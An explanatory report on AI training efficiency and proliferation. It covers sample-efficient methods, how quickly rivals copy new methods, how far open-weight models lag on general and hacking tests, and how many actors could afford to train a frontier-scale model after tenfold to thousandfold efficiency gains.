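Later work supports using ensembles when text is scarce. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang and Miao, 2026) found that averaging several networks delays the point at which repeated passes over the same text start to hurt performance, and can beat a single larger network at the same budget. In their theory, a developer who gains compute but no new text should increase the number of networks at least as fast as the training time for each one.

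Game-playing programs can also use more compute to make up for having less data. EfficientZero learns a model of how a game works and uses it to predict the results of possible moves. As the model improves, the program uses it to reanalyze old games and learn from them again. Version 2, which Wang and colleagues described in 2024, played 26 Atari games for about two hours each. Its median score was 1.29 times that of a human player, and it beat the human score in 15 of the games.

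The program learns more from each real move by doing more computation on it. If it examines 50 imagined moves before making one real move, it must run its networks at least 50 times. It also fails badly in some games that require long exploration, because imagined practice helps little until the program has discovered what earns points. In Private Eye, it scored about 100 points, while the human player scored about 70,000.

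A few methods save both data and compute. In 2026 Lee and colleagues briefly trained a language model on artificial patterns that spread across a grid according to hidden rules, before giving it any ordinary text. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. About 160 million tokens of patterns prepared it better than ten times as much web text, apparently because it had learned to look for rules in its input.

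Specialised training may be another exception. Kim and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter model and continued its training on mathematical text. Averaging the predictions of four copies, each trained on 4 billion tokens, gave better results than a single model trained on the full 73 billion. The four copies together process 16 billion tokens per pass, so if each made four passes or fewer, they also used less compute than one pass over the full collection. But Meta had already trained the starting model on trillions of tokens.

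Developers had little reason to look for methods like these while fresh text was easy to get, so there are probably more easy gains to find. Once those run out, further savings in data will probably require more compute, as most of the larger savings already do. If so, a more sample-efficient AI would still take a lot of compute to train, and the developers with the most compute would keep their advantage.

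### Could a brain-like method need very little compute?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects that such an AI would need far less compute. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that a brain-like method could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022.

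These two figures roughly agree. A fast gaming card does about 10^14 operations a second, or 3 × 10^21 in a year. At 2025 prices, that much training compute costs about $3,000. Grok 4 took more than 100,000 times as much compute. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system.

Byrnes's main argument is that the human brain already does what no AI can. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks they all run roughly the same learning method. The instructions for building the cortex fit in the genome, so the method can't be extremely complicated. People have used it to invent farming, science and computers, none of which evolution prepared them for. He also points out that LSTMs and Transformers improve with compute at different rates, so the amount of compute language models need is weak evidence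 of how much a quite different method would need.

But a learning method can be simple to write down and still need a lot of compute to run. Byrnes bases his estimate on his own view of which calculations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend that view in that essay. He has also said that human sample efficiency isn't his main reason for expecting training to need little compute.

A rough calculation shows why the brain could do a great deal of work per word and still use little compute overall. Suppose each of its 100 trillion synapses does one useful operation a second. Over 18 years, or 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, this gives

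10^14 × 5.7 × 10^8 = 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 2.7 × 10^14 operations for every word the person hears or reads. Training a network with 5 trillion parameters takes about 3 × 10^13 operations per token if the network uses all of them, so the brain does about nine times as many operations per word as the network does per token. Yet the brain's total is nearly 10,000 times smaller than Grok 4's, because a person hears and reads far fewer words than Grok 4 was trained on. If each synapse does a hundred useful operations a second, the brain's total is 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, still about 90 times less than Grok 4's.

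Both totals are well above what one gaming card can do in a year, and memory is another obstacle. At half a byte per parameter, 100 trillion parameters would take up 50 terabytes, more than a thousand gaming cards can hold. Byrnes replies that much of the brain's machinery may be irrelevant to its useful work. Fully describing a transistor, for example, takes a complicated physical model, but in a computer it just acts as a switch. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has measured how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse.

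Critics of Byrnes's estimate think that human learning comes from ingredients researchers already know about, such as imagined practice, replayed memories, large networks and useful starting assumptions. Most of these require compute in current AI systems. Byrnes has answered that imagined practice can't explain the gap. AlphaZero could perhaps learn the rules of a game from 100 real games and simulate the other 40 million, but people don't have time to play 40 million games, real or imagined. He also says that no one has a general method that could learn from 18 years of varied experience and then master driving in 30 hours.

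He is right that no such method exists today. This is evidence that an idea is missing, but we can infer little from it about how much compute the idea would need. The critics' evidence has a similar weakness, because it covers only methods already found. They doubt that a human-level AI could be trained with even a thousand times the compute of a gaming card. A thousand cards running for a year would do about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and cost a few million dollars, so the critics' lower limit doesn't rule out a method that would be cheap for a frontier developer.

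Another objection is that AI companies spend billions of dollars on research and would have found such a method if it existed. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable fields, but he compares finding one to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. He notes that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find, and a simple learning method could be just as hard to discover.

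### What have companies shown so far?

Two start-ups have raised large sums to close the gap. One of them, Flapping Airplanes, began in late 2025 and says that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models (The Decoder, *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*). It is considering replacements for basic parts of training, including gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters. It raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion in October, at a valuation of $6 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*).

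Flapping Airplanes' founders have been less certain about compute. In January, co-founder Aidan Smith suspected that data-efficient models might be larger than current ones, because the brain uses more compute per token, according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation* (2026). The company planned to spend most of the money it raised on compute. By October it described its aim as training models with less data and less compute. It was also writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and co-founder Asher Spector told Bloomberg that even 10% more performance per chip would be very valuable. Such a gain would make training cheaper without reducing the amount of compute required.

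Core Automation has a more modest target. Its founder, the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, wants models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. Axios (2026) reported in August that the company was trying to raise up to $500 million. The company is also working on designs that should scale better than Transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. If those designs work, the gain would grow with compute and help large developers most.

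Flapping Airplanes had no product in October, and Sacra's *Core Automation's narrow timing risk* says Core Automation had none in May. Public reports on the two companies describe goals and fundraising but no measured savings in data or compute. The experiments on ensembles and repeated text have produced savings, mostly between 2-fold and 20-fold, far below the 100-fold or million-fold that the companies talk about.

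### Which combinations would let more people build powerful AI?

A new method can change data and compute needs separately. The table compares what a developer would need to reach the same ability as before.

| Data | Compute | Example | Effect on who can build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less | Less | Practice on artificial patterns; Byrnes's brain-like method | Many more developers, if the saving is large |
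| Less | More | Large ensembles | Fewer developers overall, but it helps those with many chips and little data |
| More | Less | Chinchilla's division of compute | More developers, if they can get the data |
| More | More | Small models trained for unusually long | Fewer developers, though the finished model is cheap to run |

A method that needs less data but more compute could still let some new developers build dangerous AI. For example, a government with thousands of chips but no access to the expert demonstrations that leading companies buy could use its chips to make up for the missing data. A small company with the data but few chips would gain nothing.

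Chinchilla shows how more data can replace compute. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but performed better with a quarter of the parameters and four times as much text. Matching Gopher by Chinchilla's method would therefore have taken less compute than Gopher did. Anyone who could download enough text could copy this method, but a method that relied on data from paid experts would be harder to copy.

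Some developers now train small models on 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the usual 20, because small models cost less to run. The extra training makes the model more expensive to build but much more useful to someone who downloads or steals it.

Only a method that needs less data and less compute would clearly let many more groups train a powerful model from scratch. But researchers can later reduce the compute a method needs, as they did for self-play training in Go with KataGo. If a company discovered how to train a model on very little data, but only by using a huge amount of compute, other researchers would have a strong reason to look for a version that needs less compute.

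## How quickly would other developers copy a new AI method?

Other developers have matched most recent AI advances within about two to seven months, even when the inventor explained little about how they worked. In each case, though, the inventor had already shown publicly what the new system could do. A company that used a new learning algorithm privately might keep it to itself for much longer.

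### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models are the best recent case, because they came from a new training method and not just from larger training runs. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It described the method in general terms and showed that more training with it gave better results, but it hid the model's written reasoning from users, partly so that rivals couldn't train on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model that November and released the finished version, R1, on 20 January 2025, along with its trained parameters and a paper explaining the method. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind the closed frontier.

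Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses 4 × 10^25 for o1. At 2025 prices, that compute would cost about $4 million for R1 and $40 million for o1. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little compute. Most of R1's compute, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, went into DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary language model that DeepSeek started from.

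The method was unusually easy to copy because a company could add it cheaply to a language model it already had. To copy a better algorithm for the first stage of training, other developers would have to train a new model from the beginning, which could take about three months.

It is also unclear which date to count from. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it, but OpenAI must have had it for some time by then. In November 2023, Reuters reported on a secret OpenAI project called Q*, which many people now regard as a forerunner of o1. Counting from that report, DeepSeek took 14 months. DeepSeek had also done part of the work before o1 appeared. In February 2024 it published GRPO, the procedure it later used to reinforce R1's successful attempts.

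### AlphaFold and its copies

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. AlphaFold 2 won a prediction contest at the end of 2020, and DeepMind published the full method on 15 July 2021. On the same day, a team led by University of Washington researchers published RoseTTAFold, which it had built knowing only the outline of DeepMind's design. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or four weeks on 64 graphics chips, compared with 3 × 10^21 FLOP for AlphaFold 2.

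RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not match it. On a measure of how well the predicted shapes match the real ones, it scored 80% on the contest's proteins, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Academics did not match AlphaFold 2 with a model they had trained themselves until OpenFold appeared in 2022, and by then they had DeepMind's code to work from.

AlphaFold 3 followed in May 2024, with a detailed paper but no code. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1, that September. In November a group at MIT released Boltz-1, which also came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy, and let anyone use its code and parameters, including commercially. The two models came about four and six months after AlphaFold 3.

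Protein prediction methods are relatively easy to copy because the main training data are in a public database, a regular contest shows whether a copy works, and an academic group can afford the chips. Someone copying a method for training frontier language models would have none of these advantages to the same degree.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can test an open-weight model against the best closed models, so there are many more measurements of the lag between them than of how long famous replications took. But an open model may catch up through better data or more compute, so the lag doesn't measure how long it takes to copy a particular method.

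In early 2026, the best open models were probably about six months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, estimated an average lag of four months from January to late May, up from three in an earlier study covering 2023 to 2025. For each day, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. This standard is lenient, because the open model only had to come out ahead in 5% of statistical resamples. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag rises to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds the frontier has risen since o1.

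Raschka uses a different index and measures each model on the day its developer released the parameters. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks each model can complete and puts the lag at 4.4 months.

Hacking is the best-measured dangerous capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short hacking tasks and on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models from 2025.

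Other tests give similar results. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares the model's general abilities with those of earlier closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) analyzes Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tests a newer model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, on three harder simulated networks.

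| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available, January–May 2026 | General index | Varies | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General abilities | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General index | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General index | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | Raschka |
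| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | Varies | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated attacks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months | AISI |

### What the public comparisons miss

These lags start on the day a company releases a closed model, which may be months after it finished training. The real lag is

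public lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If a follower releases its model four months after the leader, but the leader held its finished model for three months and the follower for only a week, the real lag is almost seven months.

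Companies also keep some models from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners so that they could fix security flaws before attackers had a similar model. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but their finding fits the independent measurements.

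Benchmarks cause a different error, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. In CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, the model scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The wider gap on PortBench suggests that tuning matters, because developers can't tune a model to a test they have never seen, though PortBench may just be better at separating strong models.

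Whether GLM-5.3 appears ahead or behind depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one public benchmark for finding known security flaws. On the broader index that Barry used, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

The open-weight lag can also overestimate how long a second developer will take to reach a capability. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models within two weeks of each other that all scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index. They may not have copied one another, since all three have large research teams and plenty of compute. But all three could build systems at that level months before anyone could download one.

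### Does copied data explain the short lags?

These lags are a poor guide to how an algorithm spreads if Patel's explanation of them on the Dwarkesh Podcast is right. He thinks that better data drives most progress, and that followers get it by distilling a leader's model. Distillation doesn't give them the model's training tricks or the details of its design. He argues that if those were the main source of progress, catching up would be harder than it has been.

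Distillation clearly works. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on 800,000 examples from R1, or about 4 billion tokens. On a hard mathematics test, R1 solved 80% of the problems, a smaller model with 32 billion parameters solved 73%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 29%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its smaller models. It tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad set of skills several-fold, and by much more for a narrow set. A group that wants only one dangerous skill might therefore save the most compute.

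But we would also expect short lags if methods leak quickly through papers and people. Patel assumes they don't. The R1 case is evidence against his argument, because DeepSeek reproduced a training method while OpenAI was hiding the text that a follower would most want to copy.

Lambert doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it with much more practice on more varied tasks. That practice requires simulated work environments with automatic scoring, and software to run them at scale. Developers can't extract either from a rival model's answers, but they can buy some of the environments. According to Lambert, American data companies now sell to Chinese developers, and may be selling them the same environments that American developers use. Patel could therefore be right that data is important but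 wrong about how most of it spreads.

If data explains the short lags, they are weak evidence of how quickly developers would copy a secret algorithm. A model's answers show what it can do, but they may reveal nothing about the algorithm used to train it. Distillation could still spread the abilities that a new algorithm produced, as long as ordinary training can teach them. A student model could probably learn to find security flaws this way, but it probably couldn't learn to learn faster. If a new system could master an unfamiliar job from 20 hours of practice, a student trained on its answers would pick up the jobs the system had already mastered but would still need the usual amount of data for the next one.

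### How could the algorithm itself get out?

Developers can copy a new method most reliably when it has been published. The R1 paper and the AlphaFold 3 paper both gave other teams enough detail to work from. But leading companies have become much more secretive about language models, and OpenAI withheld the size of the network, the data and the training method from its 2023 report on GPT-4. Developers of open models still publish a lot, and Epoch AI points out that rich companies read their papers too. A major advance by a small open developer would probably reach the largest companies within months, but one by a large company might not reach small developers.

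Knowing that something works helped the RoseTTAFold and DeepSeek teams, as it had helped Karmarkar's rivals. The RoseTTAFold and DeepSeek teams also had a rough description of the method. If a model were trained with a secret algorithm, its users might notice only that it was better or cheaper than expected. More compute, better data or a price cut could also explain that, so rivals might not know there was a new algorithm to look for.

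A researcher who changes jobs can take an algorithm to the new employer from memory. This would work well for an idea that fits on a page, but less well for a method that depends on hundreds of settings known to different people. Researchers move both ways between rich and poor developers, but the rich ones pay more. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Nobody has counted how many methods have spread through hiring. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2–3% when others working on similar technology increased their research by 10%. This suggests that knowledge leaks between firms, but it doesn't show how fast.

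Rivals may also discover the same algorithm independently. For example, in 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the same encryption method that three American researchers published as RSA in 1977. The Americans knew nothing about his work, which GCHQ kept secret until 1997. GCHQ's lead lasted about four years. Far more people work on AI today than worked on cryptography then, which should shorten such a lead, but one example isn't enough to estimate by how much.

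Theft is the hardest route to assess, because victims may not know about it or may not report it. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. That year, US prosecutors also charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files, many of them about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers. An algorithm is easier to steal than a trained model, because its key idea might fit in one message, whereas a model's parameters can fill terabytes. The thief would still have to make the algorithm work, which took outsiders years in the case of interior-point methods, even with the main idea in print.

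### Can copying make up for a lack of compute?

A developer that learns a new method still needs compute to use it. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In a review for Epoch, Anson Ho concludes that copying probably can't make up for a tenfold gap. The leader keeps improving while a follower trains its copy, and can also copy the follower's ideas. MiniMax and Z.ai still use more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently can't take everything they need from others. Ho thinks distillation narrows the gap several-fold, and he allows that a breakthrough as large as reasoning training could be an exception to his conclusion.

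His conclusion is about who can compete at the frontier. Matching a model from half a year ago is easier, as two entries in Epoch AI's data show. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scores 150 on the index, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scores 148, which is within the margin of error. The compute estimates are

GPT-5: 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Kimi K2.5: 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

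6.6 × 10^25 ÷ 5.8 × 10^24 ≈ 11

If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, ordinary progress explains about a threefold saving over that period. Distillation, tuning to benchmarks and error could account for the remaining factor of four. The GPT-5 figure is also speculative. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scores about 154, so Moonshot had made up for a tenfold gap in compute without catching the leader.

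For a dangerous capability, the number of developers who have passed the level at which harm becomes possible matters more than who is ahead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, which trails the frontier, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000.

A large leap would make the compute gap even less protective. Suppose a leader finds a hundredfold efficiency gain, and a follower with a tenth of its compute learns the method six months later. If the gain is the same at both scales, the follower can now train a model that would have taken ten times the leader's entire compute under the old method. The leader can use the same method to build a better model, but the follower can still pass any danger level below its own new limit.

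### What if the leader's own AI finds the leap?

An AI system inside a leading company might discover the next algorithm and immediately start improving it. Very few people would need to know how it worked, so hiring and gossip would spread it more slowly. The company could also progress faster than its rivals until they copied the algorithm.

How quickly other developers could copy a new method depends on how good AI systems are at research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human attempts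 (plausible range 1.15 to 4.4) and cost about a thirtieth as much.

That efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, regardless of how much compute the model used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and hasn't sped up. The choice between these measures makes a large difference to the leader's advantage. If a follower's best research model is six months behind, the leader's is ahead by

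compute efficiency: 2^(6 ÷ 3) = 4 times

final results: 2^(6 ÷ 14.6) ≈ 1.3 times

A fourfold advantage would add a lot to a lead in compute, but a 1.3-fold advantage would add little. The tasks also provided quick, clear feedback, which the search for a new learning algorithm might not provide.

Models seem weaker at choosing what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by AI agents with papers later published by human researchers in the same fields. The agents fell well short of the human communities, and using up to 17 times as many agents did not close the gap. They were better at finding promising directions than at turning them into specific approaches. Anthropic built a smaller test, TASTE, from 92 pairs of safety research proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's preferred choices 77% of the time. The best model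 did so about 60% of the time, not far above chance.

Both tests score models on how well they agree with human researchers, which may be a poor way to measure whether a model can make a sudden large advance. The most valuable new algorithm may be one that researchers had no plans to try. A model could do badly on *IdeaTaste* and still find that algorithm, particularly if it can run thousands of experiments that use little compute and keep whatever works.

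If AI does speed up research, the leader's advantage could grow even though the replication lag stays the same. At tenfold a year, six months of progress is worth about a threefold gain in efficiency. If the leader's research went three times as fast, the same six months would be worth

10^(0.5 × 3) ≈ 32 times

By the time a follower copied the first leap, the leader would be using several later ones. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the benefits of using AI systems as researchers were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

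Rivals could also use AI to search for new methods. Opus 5.5 is on sale, so another company can use it to look for the same algorithm as Anthropic's own staff, and open-weight models with similar abilities may follow within months. If one company's AI finds an idea easily, other companies with similar models and enough chips to test the idea could probably find it too. A leading company could delay this by keeping its best research model private, but it would give up the income from selling it, and it would gain little time if a rival already had an equally good model.

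## How many actors could build a given system after a tenfold, hundredfold or thousandfold gain?

Perhaps five to ten organisations could pay for the compute to train a model like Grok 4 with the methods of 2025. A tenfold efficiency gain would raise that number to a few dozen, a hundredfold gain to several hundred and a thousandfold gain to thousands. These are rough estimates based on chip prices and the size of known computing clusters. Fewer organisations would succeed in building the model, because they would also need data, skilled staff and compute for experiments. The richest developers could use the same gain to build a much more capable model.

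### The access effect and the performance effect

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model what happens as training gets cheaper. In their model, hardware prices determine how many operations a developer can buy with a given budget, and the training method determines how much performance those operations produce. If hardware or methods improve, more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and every actor gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect).

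For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 in 2021. By 2021, people with $5 could train one, and people with $1,000 could train something better.

Pilz and colleagues describe three kinds of actor: large investors who push the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little compute. Suppose a dangerous capability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. The large investors reach that level first. By the time companies with moderate budgets reach it, the large investors have moved on to more advanced capabilities, and eventually individuals can build the original system too. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between a capability's discovery and its spread a "critical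 period", when governments and companies can prepare.

The basic model assumes that everyone has enough data, spends a constant amount and learns of each improvement at the same time, and that nobody uses an AI model someone else trained. Pilz and colleagues later relax these assumptions. In reality, leaders raise their spending quickly and keep methods secret, which extends their lead, while released or stolen models shorten it.

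The numbers below assume that all actors have equal access to the new method, so they apply once it has spread. This is the most important assumption for a sudden gain. If only the inventor knows the method, the inventor gets the whole performance effect and nobody else becomes able to build the system.

### What one training run would cost

Take a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's. In practice an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, or 40% of its theoretical maximum. The run then takes

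5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds ≈ 350 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $700 million. Epoch AI's figure of 246 million chip-hours for Grok 4 implies that xAI got about 40% more work out of each chip than assumed here, so this estimate is somewhat high.

Rents have risen since 2025. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, a guide from a company that rents out chips, gives a range of $2 to $12 an hour and cites a market median of about $3.39. At that median, the run would cost $1.2 billion. It would cost less on newer chips. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, puts the median for the latest generation at $5.45 an hour in November 2026. Nvidia's GB200, one of these chips, does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the run would cost about $760 million at that price.

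| Efficiency gain | Training compute | H100s needed for three months | Cost at $2 per H100-hour | Cost on GB200s at $5.45 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 158,000 | $700 million | $760 million |
| 10-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 15,800 | $70 million | $76 million |
| 100-fold | 5 × 10^24 | 1,580 | $7 million | $7.6 million |
| 1,000-fold | 5 × 10^23 | 158 | $0.7 million | $0.76 million |

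The table assumes that the gain holds at the scale of the original run, which some methods' gains do and others' don't.

### Who has enough chips?

Without any gain, the leading developers and a few other companies could do the run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of the leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that could do the same work). OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. The run would occupy about 9% of OpenAI's chips for three months, or about a quarter of xAI's. Amazon and Microsoft also own enough chips, and one or two Chinese companies may.

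After a tenfold gain, a single cluster of about 16,000 H100s would be enough. Epoch AI's mid-2025 data on AI supercomputers lists twelve named owners with a working cluster that large, including the carmaker Tesla, the cloud company CoreWeave, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a small cloud provider with a site in Norway. Four Chinese clusters were also large enough, but Epoch AI keeps their owners anonymous. Some entries may combine several smaller clusters, but the list clearly misses some large ones, since it shows no working Google cluster of this size.

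Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists three more owners with enough chips by July 2026: the cloud company Voltage Park, Deutsche Telekom and the French AI developer Mistral. SoftBank in Japan and Naver in South Korea each had 4,000 of the newest chips, enough to finish the run in about five months instead of three. If we also count companies that could rent the chips for $70 million, a few dozen actors seems a fair estimate.

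Few public institutions would be among the actors able to build such a system. The private sector's share of AI supercomputing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. In mid-2025, only two working public machines on Epoch AI's list were large enough: El Capitan, at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and JUPITER, at a German research centre. But governments are trying to catch up. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the American think tank CNAS, found that governments backed more new AI computing projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

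A hundredfold gain would let much smaller chip owners build the system, including the Indian cloud company E2E Networks, which has about 1,000 of the newest chips. The run would cost $7 million, which many AI start-ups, large companies in other industries, national research centres and most governments could also afford. Few of them would have to own the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that people can use many AI supercomputers remotely through cloud services, so a supercomputer's location doesn't show who is using it.

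After a thousandfold gain, the run would need only 158 chips. The cloud company Lambda has advertised clusters of 64 to 32,000 H100s or H200s, and the smallest could finish the run in about seven and a half months. Sarı's index covers 75 companies that rent out chips. Many organisations already train at this scale. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, which cost their developers hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

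| Efficiency gain | New actors who could pay for the compute | Rough total |
|---|---|---|
| None | The largest AI and cloud companies | 5–10 |
| 10-fold | Well-funded start-ups, large telecoms companies, the richest governments | A few dozen |
| 100-fold | Smaller AI companies, national research centres, most governments | Several hundred |
| 1,000-fold | University groups, small businesses, wealthy individuals, criminal groups | Thousands |

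The totals become less certain as the cost of a run falls, because nobody has counted the organisations that could spend $7 million or $700,000 on one. The world's supply of chips limits how many could train at once. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that Epoch AI put the supply at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 95 simultaneous runs at the original scale, or 95,000 after a thousandfold gain. Most of those chips are in use for other work, but by Epoch AI's count 29% belong to owners outside the five largest, enough for more than 27,000 runs after the same gain.

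### How much time would a leap remove?

Ordinary progress would eventually produce the same gains. The time it takes is

years = log(gain) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

If efficiency improves threefold a year, a tenfold gain takes 2.1 years, a hundredfold gain takes 4.2 years, and a thousandfold gain takes 6.3 years (3 ÷ 0.477, the base-10 logarithms of 1,000 and 3). If it improves tenfold a year, the same gains take 1, 2 and 3 years.

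After a sudden gain, other developers need only enough time to learn the method and train a model. If they copied the method in two to seven months, as they have with most advances recently, and trained for three months, they would finish within ten months. After a thousandfold gain, they could therefore build the system between two and five and a half years sooner than through ordinary progress. After a hundredfold gain, ordinary progress could add the remaining factor of ten in one or two years, so they would also reach a thousandfold gain sooner.

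A leap can also change the order in which actors reach a new capability. Suppose a dangerous capability would take 2 × 10^27 FLOP with the old method, four times as much as Grok 4's training used. With gradual progress, the largest developers reach it first and have time to study it. After a hundredfold leap, it takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $28 million. Any developer with the method and that much money could reach it in a single run, perhaps before a leading company had tested a model that has it. The critical period would last only as long as the inventor kept the method to itself.

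### Data, staff and failed experiments

After a large gain, staff can cost more than chips. Twenty researchers cost $7 million a year at $350,000 each, roughly what OpenAI pays junior staff. That equals the compute bill after a hundredfold gain and ten times the bill after a thousandfold gain. At those salaries, a project would cost nearly $8 million after a thousandfold gain, and several hundred organisations could afford it, rather than thousands. Academics, volunteers and government employees work for less, but they still need the skill to keep a large run going.

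AI systems could do some of this work, since they can already choose experiments far more cheaply than human experts. If small groups can rent these systems, the shortage of skilled people will be less of a barrier to late builders than it is now.

A follower without a complete recipe would also need compute for experiments. If the final run took a tenth of the follower's research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the follower would need ten times the compute in the table. A hundredfold gain would then help that follower as much as a tenfold gain helps someone with a complete recipe. Published code and settings would affect the number of builders about as much as another tenfold efficiency gain.

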